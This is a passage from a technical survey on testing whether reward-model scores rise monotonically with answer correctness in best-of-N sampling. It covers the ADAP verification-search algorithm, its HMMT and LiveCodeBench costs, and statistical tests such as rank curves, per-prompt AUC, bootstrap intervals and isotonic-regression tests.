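A compromise is to draw a fixed batch of N answers and return a random one from those that reach the threshold. Iyengar shows that its accuracy is the precision multiplied by 1 − (1 − q)^N, counting a batch with no accepted answer as a failure. This accuracy never falls as N grows, whether or not the score is monotone, but it can't exceed the precision. The accuracy of best-of-N approaches the success rate at the top of the ranking. If h never falls as the score rises, that rate is at least as high as the precision, so best-of-N has at least as high a limit. In the failing example,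 the threshold method has the higher limit if it accepts both upper levels, which has the same effect at large N as merging them.

### Searching with an expensive checker

Dughmi and colleagues study systems that check answers before returning one. Suppose it costs g to generate and score an answer and v to check it. The system draws answers, sees their scores, chooses which to check, and stops when one passes. The total cost is

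g × (answers drawn) + v × (answers checked),

and the aim is to keep its expected value low. The prompt must be solvable, since otherwise the search would never end.

Assume first that the system knows h and how common each score is. Let J* be the lowest possible expected cost of starting from scratch. Once an answer with score r is in hand, checking it costs v and has probability h(r) of ending the search, which saves J*. The check is worthwhile if h(r)·J* is more than v, or in other words if h(r) is above the break-even rate τ = v/J*. Otherwise the system should discard the answer and draw another. The value of τ is the unique solution of

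v · E[max(h(R) − τ, 0)] = τ · g,

where R is the score of a random answer. Dughmi and colleagues prove that no other strategy has a lower expected cost, even one that stores answers to check later.

In the monotone example, with g = 1 and v = 10, checking only the answers that score 9 takes 32.5 units on average, compared with 32.9 for also checking those that score 5 and 41.3 for checking everything. Checking the 5s raises the average because their success rate of 0.3 is just below the break-even rate of 10/32.5, or 0.308. If each draw took 2 units instead of 1, it would be better to check the 5s too, for an average of 37.1 units instead of 40.

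The rule sets a threshold on the success rate, not on the score. If h is monotone, the best policy is always to check every answer above some score. If h rose and then fell, it might be best to check only the answers in a middle band of scores and discard those above it.

### How ADAP works

A real system knows neither h nor the distribution of scores. Dughmi and colleagues designed an algorithm called ADAP that finds a suitable cutoff while it works on the prompt. Imagine a cutoff that a share q of answers reach, and let s be the share that reach it and are also correct. It takes about 1/s draws to get one such answer, and about q/s of the answers drawn will need checking. ADAP does not know q or s, so it tries combinations of draws and checks in powers of two, starting with the cheapest:

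1. Set a cost range for the round, twice as high as in the round before.
2. Consider every pair of powers of two (draws and checks, with no more checks than draws) whose total cost falls in that range. Note the largest number of draws, D, and the largest number of checks, C, in any of these pairs. If there are no such pairs, go to the next round.
3. Draw 2D new answers, score them, and add them to a pool of unchecked answers.
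4. Check up to 6C answers from the pool in order of score, highest first. Return the first one that passes, and remove the ones that fail.
5. If none passes, start the next round with the remaining pool.

When checking an answer takes ten times the resources of drawing one, the first active round draws 8 answers and checks up to 6. The next draws 32 and checks up to 12, and both numbers double each round after that.

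If h never falls as the score rises, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154·J* for every solvable prompt, with any generator and any distribution of scores. The proof compares ADAP with the best possible cutoff. The cost range doubles each round, so the rounds before the first one with a high enough range together cost at most a fixed multiple of that round. That round fails with probability at most 16%, and the next with probability at most 2%. After that, the probability of failure keeps falling much faster than the cost of each round grows.

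This argument depends on monotonicity in two places. It makes the best policy a score cutoff, and it ensures that leftover answers from earlier rounds do no harm, because an old answer can displace a new one in the queue only if it scores at least as high.

The constant in ADAP's guarantee is large. Any method has to draw 1/p answers on average before a correct one appears, so J* is at least g/p. Checking every answer as it arrives costs (g + v)/p, which is at most 1 + v/g times J*, with no assumption about the scores. When v is 10g, that factor is 11. ADAP's guarantee is therefore stronger only if a check costs more than 153 times as much as a draw. At lower cost ratios, the case for ADAP depends on its measured performance. Dughmi and colleagues leave open what the best possible constant is.

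### Why some assumption is necessary

Suppose there are m equally common scores, and an answer is correct exactly when it has one particular score. Someone who knows that score draws m answers on average and checks one, for an average total of mg + v. Without that knowledge, they have to try the scores one at a time, which takes at least (m + 1)/2 checks on average. With m = 10 and v = 10g, the average total is 20g if they know the score and at least 55g if they don't.

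Dughmi and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound. They consider a set of possible functions h, each of which labels every score as always correct or always wrong, and include the function that labels everything wrong. The centered star number of the set is the largest m for which there are m scores, each of which could be the only correct one among them. For every search method, there is some case in which the expected cost is at least

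¼ · min(centered star number, v/g) · J*.

If a check uses at least as many resources as a draw, the paper also gives a method whose total resource use is at most 6J* times the same minimum, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

If h is unrestricted, the centered star number is infinite and the penalty grows in proportion to v/g. Requiring h to be monotone reduces the number to 1, because if answers at one score are correct, answers at every higher score are correct too. The number becomes infinite again if the assumption is relaxed slightly so that h may rise and then fall, with its peak anywhere, because any score could then be the only one with correct answers.

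The lower bound shows that a search needs some restriction on h, though not necessarily this one. If correctness were known never to rise with the score, the system could check the lowest scores first and do equally well. The bound also shows that the assumption matters little when a check takes about as much work as a draw, because not knowing h then increases the total work by at most a small factor.

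### What ADAP cost on HMMT and LiveCodeBench

Dughmi and colleagues tested ADAP on the 83 solvable LiveCodeBench problems and on math problems from HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. For the math test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 512 answers to each of 60 problems and solved 27 of them at least once. They counted each draw as 1 unit of effort and each check as 10, and ran each policy on ten random orderings of every problem's answers.

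The simplest alternative is to use a fixed pair of numbers for every problem, one for how many answers to draw and one for how many of the top-scoring answers to check. A difficulty-based policy groups problems by their actual success rates and uses a different pair for each group. The researchers also calculated which pair would have worked on each trial with the least drawing and checking.

| Policy | Needs labels in hindsight | Mean cost, HMMT | Mean cost, LiveCodeBench | Trials solved |
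|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAP | No | 1,819 | 748 | All |
| Best fixed pair at about ADAP's cost | Yes | 1,816 | 746 | 74.4% and 88.0% |
| Cheapest fixed pair that never fails, same for all orderings | Yes | 5,330 | 4,102 | All |
| Cheapest fixed pair that never fails, chosen per ordering | Yes | 4,597 | 3,788 | All |
| Five difficulty classes, chosen per ordering | Yes | 1,584 | 799 | All |
| Ten difficulty classes, chosen per ordering | Yes | 934 | 473 | All |
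| Cheapest pair for each trial | Yes | 602 | 180 | All |

ADAP is the only policy in the table that a system could run on new problems without first seeing the labels. The paper reports savings of 2.9 times on HMMT and 5.5 times on LiveCodeBench, relative to a single fixed pair that fails on no ordering. If the fixed pair can change with the ordering, the savings are 2.5 and 5.1 times.

These comparisons favour ADAP in two ways. They require the fixed pair never to fail, so it has to be large enough for the hardest problem. It could be smaller if the user accepted a few failures. They also count all of the fixed pair's checks, even when the first answer passes, whereas ADAP stops at its first success. A fixed policy that also stopped at its first success would need fewer checks than the table counts.

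The difficulty-based policies have the opposite bias, because they use success rates that nobody would know in advance. With ten classes chosen separately for each ordering, they used about half as much compute as ADAP on HMMT and 63% as much on LiveCodeBench. When the same ten classes and their pairs had to work on all ten orderings, the policies used 7% less compute than ADAP on HMMT and 2% more on LiveCodeBench.

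The results do not depend heavily on the assumed price of a check. With a check priced at 1 to 30 times a draw, the fixed pair chosen per ordering cost between 3.3 and 6.7 times as much as ADAP on LiveCodeBench, and between 2.4 and 2.8 times as much on HMMT. With two other generators, the ratios on HMMT were 2.8 and 2.9 at the standard price.

On average, ADAP checked 61 of the 140 programs it drew per LiveCodeBench problem, and 155 of the 274 answers it drew per HMMT problem, where the scores were less informative. Every policy in the table checks answers in order of the same scores, so the comparison measures the benefit of adjusting the effort to each prompt. Measuring the benefit of the ranking would require a policy that ignores the scores, such as checking every answer as it arrives, and the paper does not report one.

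## Checking the assumption across a whole benchmark

To test monotonicity on a benchmark, researchers need many answers to each prompt, all from the same generator at the same sampling settings, and each with a score and a correctness label. Lower-scoring answers need labels too, because the test compares their success rate with that of the top-scoring answers. Dughmi and colleagues used 512 answers per problem. Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and scored all 128,000 with four reward models. The base success rate is then the same for all four models, so any difference in best-of-N accuracy must come from the scores.

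The number of answers per prompt, K, limits how closely a tester can examine the top of the ranking. With 32 answers, the top rank represents roughly the top 3% of what the generator produces, and with 512, roughly the top 0.2%. The tester can include or exclude prompts on which every answer is wrong. These prompts contribute zero at every rank to the averages described below, so including them lowers a curve without changing where it rises or falls.

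### The rank curve

The most direct test takes three steps:

1. Sort each prompt's K answers by score, lowest first.
2. Where answers have the same score, give each of them the average label of the tied group.
3. At each rank, average the labels over all prompts.

The result is the rank curve, which estimates the average success rate at each position in the ranking. Dughmi and colleagues plot the highest score first, so a monotone score gives a falling curve in their charts.

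If h never falls on any prompt, the expected success rate never falls with rank, either on a single prompt or averaged across prompts. So if the averaged curve falls by too much to be noise, h must fall on at least one prompt.

Accuracy at a single rank is noisy because it is averaged over only one answer per problem. Its standard error can reach 5.5 percentage points with the 83 solvable LiveCodeBench problems and 9.6 with the 27 solvable HMMT problems. A raw curve with 512 points will therefore zigzag even if the score is perfectly monotone, so Dughmi and colleagues draw a rolling mean alongside it. Smoothing can hide a real fall in the last few ranks, which matter most when N is large, so a tester should look at those ranks separately.

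### Top-k coverage against random-k coverage

Top-k coverage is the share of prompts for which at least one of the k highest-scoring answers is correct. A system that can afford k checks per prompt would solve that share of the benchmark. The natural baseline is the coverage of k answers picked at random. If c of a prompt's K answers are correct, random picks include a correct one with probability

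1 − C(K − c, k)/C(K, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 16 correct answers among 512, ten random picks include a correct one 27% of the time.

A tester has to calculate this baseline for each prompt before averaging. Suppose 256 of the 512 answers are correct on one prompt and only one is correct on another. Ten random picks will almost always include a correct answer on the first prompt and will include one 2% of the time on the second, so the average is 51%. Putting the average success rate of 25% into the formula would instead give more than 90%. A useful reward model might then appear worse than random.

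If monotonicity holds, the k highest-scoring answers are the ones most likely to be correct, so top-k coverage is at least as high as random-k coverage at every k, apart from noise. But top-k coverage can also stay at or above the random baseline when monotonicity fails. In one of the earlier examples, the success rates were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 from the lowest score level to the highest. Top-k coverage in that example is never below the baseline, although the success rate falls between the low and middle levels. Coverage rises with k for every score, even a useless one, so only the gap between the two curves is evidence about the reward model.

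### The best-of-N curve

One way to estimate best-of-N accuracy is to draw N answers from a prompt's pool, see whether the top-scoring one is correct, and repeat many times. Cobbe and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues both did this. *V-STaR* points out that such estimates are expensive and can have high variance, and gives an exact formula for the average over all possible draws without replacement. If c(j) is the label of the answer at rank j, counting from the lowest score, the estimate is

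Â(N) = Σ [C(j − 1, N − 1)/C(K, N)] · c(j),

where the sum runs over ranks j from N to K. The answer at rank j wins when the draw includes it and takes the other N − 1 answers from the j − 1 ranked below it. The bracket is the share of draws in which this happens.

The weights depend on N, K and the rank, but not on the prompt, so averaging the estimates over prompts gives the same result as applying the weights once to the averaged rank curve. The best-of-N curve contains no information that the rank curve lacks, and, as the previous section showed, it can keep rising even if the rank curve dips.

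The top-ranked answer has a weight of N/K in the estimate. *V-STaR* estimates best-of-64 accuracy from 128 answers per problem, so the label of one answer has half the weight in each problem's estimate. With 512 answers, it would have one eighth. At N = K, the estimate is the label of the top-ranked answer, and accuracy for larger N can't be estimated from a pool of K answers.

The *V-STaR* formula assumes that no two answers have the same score, but ties are common. Gui and colleagues counted them in PPE (described below), a public pool with 32 answers per prompt. For the median combination of reward model and task, 73.2% of prompts had at least one tie, but only 7.0% had a tie between the fourth- and fifth-ranked answers.

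A small example shows the effect of handling ties badly. Suppose a prompt has four answers. The lowest-scoring one is wrong, the next is correct, and the top two are tied, one correct and one wrong. A program that sorts the answers has to put one of the tied pair on top.

| Treatment of the tie | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer on top | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
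| Correct answer on top | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Both labels averaged | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first two rows depend on how the sort happened to order tied answers. If the data file listed correct answers first, the same ordering could repeat on every prompt and produce a trend unrelated to the reward model. Averaging the labels of tied answers gives the exact expected accuracy when best-of-N breaks ties at random. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) gives the formula. A group of d tied answers with b answers below it contributes its average label times [C(b + d, N) − C(b, N)]/C(K, N).

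### Success rate by score bin

Grouping answers into bins makes the rank curve less noisy. The tester divides each prompt's answers by score into equal-sized bins, such as quarters or tenths, finds the success rate in each bin, and averages each bin's rate across prompts. The bins must come from each prompt's own ranking.

Isotonic regression then fits the curve that never falls and has the smallest sum of squared differences from the observed success rates. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm described earlier computes this curve by merging neighbouring bins that are out of order. Suppose the success rates in four equal bins are 0.12, 0.25, 0.41 and 0.35. The algorithm merges the last two, and the fitted rates are 0.12, 0.25, 0.38 and 0.38.

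Because the fitted curve is monotone whatever the data look like, the tester has to compare the fitted rates with the original ones rather than only plot the curve. Here they differ only because the original rate falls by six percentage points between the third and fourth bins, and the tester needs a confidence interval for that fall to judge whether it is noise.

The result also depends on bin width, since wide bins can average away a fall in accuracy and narrow ones bring back the noise. Gui and colleagues compared several bin widths and smoothing settings for the Tulu-3 8B reward model on MATH. When the model scored the question and answer together, the estimated best N ranged from 6 to 45 depending on the settings, while the exact ranks gave 68. Accuracy was nearly flat over much of that range, so small errors in the curve moved its peak a long way. When the model scored the answers alone,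 accuracy declined clearly after an early peak, and every setting put the peak at 3 or 4. Binning is useful for seeing the shape of the curve, but best-of-N accuracy should be calculated from the exact ranks.

### PPE, a public pool of labelled answers

Generating and labelling a pool is expensive, so many researchers reuse an existing one. Frick and colleagues released Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains human preferences between pairs of answers. The other part, which is relevant here, contains 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, or 81,760 answers with correctness labels.

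The prompts come from five benchmarks: MATH, MBPP-Plus, MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, GPQA for graduate-level science, and IFEval for following instructions. The answers came from four 2024 generators, two of them commercial (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku) and two of them small open-weight models (Google's Gemma-2-9b-it and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct). For each generator and benchmark, Frick and colleagues picked 500 prompts at random, or all of them if there were fewer, and sampled 32 answers to each. All 32 come from the same generator, as a test of monotonicity requires.

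They then removed prompts on which the answers were all right or all wrong, since no reward model could make a difference there. They also removed most prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers, except on benchmarks with very few valid options. This was partly to exclude multiple-choice questions that a generator occasionally gets right by guessing. They drew up to 128 of the remaining prompts per generator, for a maximum of 512 per benchmark.

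PPE's filter normally keeps a prompt only if 4 to 28 of its 32 answers are correct, so it leaves out the hardest solvable prompts, where a few high-scoring wrong answers could do the most damage. Dughmi and colleagues, by contrast, kept every problem with at least one correct answer in 512. Results averaged over all four generators mix four different versions of h, so a tester should also look at each generator separately.

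Frick and colleagues summarize each best-of-K curve, from K = 1 to K = 32, with three numbers. (Their K is the N of best-of-N.)

- **Maximum achieved performance** is the highest accuracy anywhere on the curve.
- **End score** is the accuracy at K = 32.
- **Error with respect to ground truth** is the average squared difference between the label of the chosen answer and the best label in the batch. Since labels are 0 or 1, this equals the share of batches that contained a correct answer when the reward model chose a wrong one, averaged over K.

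Only the first two numbers are relevant to monotonicity. If the end score is lower than the maximum, accuracy fell at some point as the number of samples grew, which would not happen if the scores were monotone. But the maximum can never be below the end score, and noise alone will usually create a gap between them, so the gap needs a confidence interval too. The third number measures how much achievable accuracy the reward model misses, which can be a lot even if its scores are monotone.

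### Why pooling raw scores gives the wrong answer

If answers from all prompts are pooled, a plot of success rate against raw score has no clear meaning for a reward model trained on preferences. Training fixes the scores for each prompt only up to a constant, which can vary from prompt to prompt in any way. As noted earlier, adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula. It also does not change the training loss of the verifier in *V-STaR*, which depends only on the difference between the scores of a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem.

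Consider two prompts, one hard and one easy, with two possible scores each. All four rows of the table are equally common.

| Prompt | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 2 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 5 | 0.9 |
| Easy | 6 | 0.8 |

On both prompts, higher-scoring answers are correct less often, and the AUC within each prompt is about 0.40, worse than chance. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers therefore lowers accuracy. Averaged over the two prompts, accuracy is 50% with one sample and 47.5% with two, and it approaches 45% as N grows. Pooling the answers from both prompts makes the reward model look excellent, because the pooled AUC is 0.825 and answers with scores of 5 or 6 are correct 85% of the time, compared with 15% for those with scores of 1 or 2.

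The pooled AUC is high because most of its comparisons are between answers to different prompts, and the easy prompt has both most of the correct answers and the higher scores. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt.

Adding 10 to both scores on the hard prompt, which makes them 11 and 12, changes neither the rankings that best-of-N uses nor the AUC within each prompt. But the pooled AUC drops from 0.825 to 0.125.

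Outcome models, which learn to predict the correctness label, are different because their scores are supposed to be comparable across prompts. A good outcome model should give higher scores on easy problems. This helps in deciding how many samples a problem needs, but it also raises the pooled AUC without helping to choose among answers to one problem. The effect can be large because problems vary widely in difficulty. Sarkar and Baichoo studied 185 pools, each containing one generator's answers to one benchmark, scored by one reward model or other verifier. When N was 64, differences between questions typically accounted for about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer was correct.

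Frick and colleagues reduce the problem by rescaling the scores before calculating AUC. On each prompt, the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which removes the unknown constant. In the example above, the pooled AUC after rescaling is 0.45, which is correctly below chance. Unlike ranks, the rescaled scores are still sensitive to outliers. If one answer has an extremely high score, the other 31 are squeezed together near 0, and their comparisons with answers to other prompts depend on that outlier.

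### What averaging by rank still hides

Averaging by rank avoids comparing answers to different prompts. In the example, the lower-ranked answers have success rates of 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.55. The higher-ranked ones have rates of 0.1 and 0.8, which average 0.45, so the rank curve falls, as it should.

But an average can rise even when many of the curves in it fall. Suppose a benchmark has 27 prompts, and a tester divides the answers to each into a lower-scoring half and a higher-scoring half. On 19 prompts the success rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5. On the other 8 it falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The averages are

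lower half: (19 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.5)/27 = 0.22

higher half: (19 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.1)/27 = 0.38.

The rank curve rises by 16 percentage points even though the reward model ranks answers backwards on 30% of the prompts. The other aggregate tests don't reveal these backwards rankings either. If all the answers within each half have the same score, best-of-N accuracy averaged over the benchmark rises from 30% towards 38% as N grows, but on the 8 inverted prompts it falls towards 10%.

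The average is the right measure for someone who cares only about total accuracy on this benchmark, and best-of-N does improve it. ADAP's guarantee, however, applies to each prompt separately. On an inverted prompt, ADAP would start by checking the answers least likely to be correct, and the aggregate curve would not show this. Finding such prompts requires testing each prompt on its own, for example by calculating its AUC.

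Gui and colleagues note that averaging can also produce a curve with several peaks, even if the success rate on every prompt rises to a single peak and then falls. This could happen when easy prompts peak at a low rank and hard ones at a high rank. In such cases, they recommend separate curves for groups of prompts.

### Confidence intervals by resampling prompts

A benchmark with 27 prompts and 512 answers to each has 13,824 labelled answers, but these are not all independent evidence of how the reward model behaves on similar problems. If the model ranks wrong answers above correct ones on one prompt, all 512 answers to that prompt reflect the same fault. More answers to that prompt would measure the fault more precisely, but would not show how common it is across prompts.

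The bootstrap, a standard method for estimating uncertainty, can take account of this if it resamples whole prompts:

1. Draw as many prompts as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers to each prompt drawn, and recalculate the curve.
3. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results at each point.

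In the example with 19 rising and 8 falling prompts, the observed rise is 0.16. Resampling prompts gives a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.28, while resampling individual answers gives 0.15 to 0.18, which is about nine times narrower. The wider interval is appropriate for a claim about similar problems in general, because another 27 problems could easily include more inverted ones.

The narrow interval applies only if the claim is about these 27 problems. In that case there is no uncertainty about which problems are included, and the only randomness is in the generator's answers. Sarkar and Baichoo distinguish between a fixed list of questions like this and the population the questions came from. A paper that reports "accuracy on MATH-500" may be making a claim about the fixed list alone, but one that recommends a reward model for mathematics is making a claim about the wider population.

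To test for a fall between two points, the tester should calculate the difference between them in every resample and find the interval for that difference. Separate intervals for the two points can overlap even when the fall is real, because a hard prompt lowers both points together.

Choosing which points to compare after seeing the curve can also exaggerate a decline. The highest point of a noisy curve is probably there partly by luck, so the drop after it looks larger than it is. Gui and colleagues allow for this with simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to cover every comparison they might have chosen. They count a decline in best-of-N accuracy as real only if the 95% interval for the drop from the peak to the largest N lies entirely above zero.

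Guaranteeing accuracy at every point on the curve at once takes many more answers than estimating the curve. Sarkar and Baichoo consider a list of 100 questions and every N from 1 to 64. Sampling 64 answers to each question, 6,400 in all, gives an unbiased estimate of the whole curve. A standard fixed design needs 192,000 answers to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every point is within about 3 percentage points of the truth. Their own method needed 79,133 on questions from MMLU-Pro. It covers every question in each round and compares pairs of independent runs on the same question, so differences between questions don't increase the number of answers it needs. The bootstrap needs fewer answers but doesn't give this guarantee. On their stored pools, a 95% band from resampling answers within questions missed the true curve in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3%.

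These figures are for a fixed list. To extend the guarantee to the population behind the list, Sarkar and Baichoo widen the band by

√(log(2N_max/α)/(2m)),

where m is the number of questions, N_max is the largest N, and α is the additional probability of error. With 100 questions, N_max = 64 and α = 0.05, this adds 20 percentage points on each side. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 1,570 questions. The formula is conservative, and it applies to the accuracy at each N, whereas the change from one N to another is usually easier to measure. But the number of answers per question does not appear in it, so sampling more answers to the same 100 questions would not reduce the margin at all.

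## Checking the assumption within a single prompt

To find the prompts on which a reward model ranks answers backwards, a tester has to examine each prompt separately, using only the few hundred answers sampled for it. On hard prompts, those answers often provide too little evidence because few of them are correct.

### AUC on one prompt

The usual starting point is the prompt's own AUC, which is calculated from a sample by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one. A pair counts as 1 if the correct answer scores higher, ½ if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the average over all pairs.

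Suppose a prompt has these six answers:

| Score | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | correct | correct | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |

Three correct and three wrong answers make nine pairs. The correct answer that scores 9 beats all three wrong ones, for 3 points. The one that scores 7 ties with one wrong answer and beats two, for 2.5 points. The one that scores 4 beats only the answer that scores 2, for 1 point. The AUC is 6.5/9, or 0.72.

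With 512 answers, using ranks is quicker. We number the answers from the lowest score up, giving tied answers their average rank. The correct answers above have ranks 2, 4.5 and 6, which add up to 12.5. With m correct and n wrong answers, we subtract m(m + 1)/2, the smallest total that m ranks can have, from this sum and divide the result by mn. This gives (12.5 − 6)/9, which is 0.72 again.

An AUC clearly below 0.5 is evidence against monotonicity, but, as shown earlier, one above 0.5 does not establish it.

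### The same measure for model confidence

Researchers who study language models' confidence in their own answers use nearly the same measure. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) takes a vote among sampled answers and weights each answer by the model's confidence in it. The weights help only if confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question. The paper therefore measures Within-Question Discrimination, which is how often the correct answer has the higher confidence when one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question are compared.

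*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) computes the AUC separately for each question, because pooling answers across questions is misleading here, as it is with reward models. In the paper's example, the AUC is 0.9 when the answers to an easy and a hard question are pooled, but 0.5 within each question.

The two papers combine results across questions differently. Within-Question Discrimination gives equal weight to every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, while *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* gives equal weight to every question, leaving out those whose answers are all right or all wrong. With 512 answers per question, a question with 256 correct answers has 65,536 pairs and one with a single correct answer has 511, so counting pairs gives the first about 128 times the weight of the second. This makes the result less noisy but means it mostly describes questions of medium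 difficulty.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* also reports that discrimination rises almost steadily with the gap in confidence between the two answers. This is a weaker property than monotonicity, as the earlier example of three equally common score levels with success rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 shows. Among pairs with exactly one correct answer, the correct one scores higher 59% of the time if the levels are adjacent and 79% of the time if they are two apart. Discrimination therefore rises with the gap even though the top level has half the success rate of the middle one.

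### How much of the spread is luck

Dughmi and colleagues plot the AUCs of all their solvable prompts as a histogram and report the mean, the median, the quartiles and the share above 0.5. The quartiles help find failures that the mean can miss. If the lower quartile is below 0.5, the reward model scored incorrect answers above correct ones more often than the reverse on at least a quarter of the prompts.

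If the scores had nothing to do with correctness, about half the prompts would still have an AUC above 0.5 by chance. With 27 prompts, the number above 0.5 would be between 9 and 18 about 95% of the time, so even a share of two thirds would be weak evidence that the scores are related to correctness.

How far luck can move a single AUC depends on the number of correct answers. If the score carries no information and there are no ties, the ranks of the m correct answers are a random selection from all m + n ranks. The variance of the AUC is then

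(m + n + 1)/(12mn).

For 512 answers, this gives the following values.

| Correct answers | Standard error of the AUC | Range covering 95% of AUCs with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

If only one of the answers to a prompt is correct, the AUC is the share of wrong answers that score lower than the correct one. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, every possible AUC is equally likely, so one such prompt in ten will have an AUC above 0.9 by luck, and one in ten below 0.1.

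When correct answers are rare, the variance is close to 1/(12m), where m is the number of correct answers, so more sampling helps only by producing more correct answers. If 1% of the answers to a prompt are correct, bringing the standard error down to 0.05 takes about 3,400 answers.

Hard prompts therefore tend to spread towards both ends of the histogram, and a low AUC on one of them is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the true AUC is 0.7. Monotonicity then holds, because the success rate rises with the score everywhere. But if the sample contains one correct answer and many wrong ones, its AUC will be below 0.5 about 23% of the time.

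The variance formula applies only when there is no signal. To put a confidence interval around an AUC of 0.8, a tester can resample the correct and the wrong answers separately. If there is only one correct answer, every resample contains that same answer, so the interval is far too narrow.

### Prompts with no correct answer

An AUC can be computed for a prompt only if its sampled answers include both a correct and a wrong one. Dughmi and colleagues found that 83 of 329 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems were solvable, as were 27 of 60 math problems. Their AUCs therefore cover about a quarter of the coding problems and fewer than half of the math problems. The paper lists the restriction to solvable prompts as a limitation.

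The restriction makes sense for ADAP, whose guarantee covers only solvable prompts. But a prompt with no correct answer among 512 may still be solvable. If one answer in 5,000 is correct, a sample of 512 will contain no correct answer 90% of the time. On such prompts, a system would have to sample thousands of answers and use the scores to pick out a correct one. An AUC distribution from 512 answers gives almost no evidence about whether the scores are accurate enough to do this.

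The selection also makes hard prompts look easier than they are. If one answer in 512 is correct on average, 37% of 512-answer samples will have no correct answer and drop out. The remaining samples have an average of 1.6 correct answers instead of 1. The AUC does not have this bias, because the correct answers in the remaining samples are still a random draw from all the correct answers the generator could give.

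The set of solvable prompts changes with the generator and the sample size. When Dughmi and colleagues replaced their HMMT generator with Qwen2.5-14B or DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 22 problems were solvable instead of 27. Mean AUC could differ between two generators because the problems differ, so a fair comparison uses only the problems that both solved. Sampling 5,000 answers per prompt instead of 512 would add harder prompts and could lower the mean AUC even with the same reward model.

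### Testing for a fall in the success rate

The simplest formal test rejects monotonicity when the AUC is too far below 0.5 to be explained by chance. With 512 answers, rejection at the 5% level requires an AUC below 0.45 if 100 are correct, below 0.29 if five are correct, and below 0.05 if only one is correct. If the true AUC is above 0.5, this test is unlikely to detect a fall in h, and detecting one requires a test that uses the shape of the whole curve.

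Isotonic regression, which the previous section applied to bins, also works on one prompt's individual answers. The six answers above, ordered from lowest score to highest, have labels of 0, 1, 0, ½, ½ and 1, with the tied pair averaged. The answer that scores 4 is correct and the one that scores 5 is wrong, so the algorithm averages their labels. The fitted success rates are 0, ½, ½, ½, ½ and 1.

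The algorithm merges whenever a wrong answer outscores a correct one, even by chance, so the tester needs to check whether the merging changed more than noise alone would.

The ROC curve can be used to measure this. Merging replaces the curve's dents with straight lines, which produces the smallest concave curve that lies on or above it, called its least concave majorant. In the example, the ROC curve has a dent with corners at (⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, 1). The majorant runs straight from the first corner to the last, which adds a triangle with an area of 1/18 and raises the area under the curve from 0.72 to 0.78.

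Carolan and Tebbs (2005), in *Nonparametric tests for and against likelihood ratio ordering in the two-sample problem*, based a test on this gap. ("Likelihood ratio ordering" means that L never falls, which is equivalent to monotonicity.) They measured the gap as either the area between the curve and its cover or the largest distance between them, then multiplied it by √(mn/(m + n)) because noise makes smaller notches in larger samples.

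The rejection threshold depends on how large the gap could be by chance if monotonicity holds. That depends on the true curve, which is unknown, so Carolan and Tebbs used the diagonal, where the score carries no information, because they took it to be the worst case. Beare and Moon (2014), in *Nonparametric tests of density ratio ordering*, proved that the diagonal is the worst case for the area and the root-mean-square distance. It is not the worst case for the largest distance, for which no fixed threshold is safe for every concave curve.

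The error matters for reward models because it occurs with concave curves that start steeply, as a good reward model's curve does. Beare and Moon simulated a curve with an initial slope of 9, which means that 90% of the highest-scoring answers are correct when there are equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. With 500 of each, the largest-distance test wrongly rejected this curve in about 60% of trials, although its nominal error rate was 5%, while the area test almost never rejected it.

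### What the tests can detect

Beare and Moon also measured how often the area test detects real violations. The success rates below follow from their curves if half the answers are correct.

| Success rate from lowest to highest score | AUC | 20 of each | 50 of each | 500 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 50% (no violation) | 0.50 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Falls from 67% to 0% | 0.33 | 58% | 88% | 100% |
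| Rises from 31% to 61%, then falls back | 0.50 | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Falls from 69% to 39%, then rises back | 0.50 | 7% | 10% | 89% |

The test quickly detects a score that ranks answers backwards across its whole range. But if the success rate doubles and then halves again as the score rises, the test has only an 11% chance of detecting the fall with 50 correct and 50 wrong answers.

Hard prompts are even worse because few of the sampled answers are correct. Judging by the scaling factor √(mn/(m + n)), a sample of 512 answers with five correct is about as informative as a sample of ten correct and ten incorrect answers. With 100 correct, it is about as informative as 160 of each.

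Using the diagonal as the worst case makes the test very cautious when the reward model is good. A small dent in a curve that lies well above the diagonal seldom produces a gap large enough to cross the threshold. Beare and Shi, in *An improved bootstrap test of density ratio ordering*, replace the fixed threshold with one that depends on the data:

1. Draw the ROC curve and its concave cover, and measure the gap between them.
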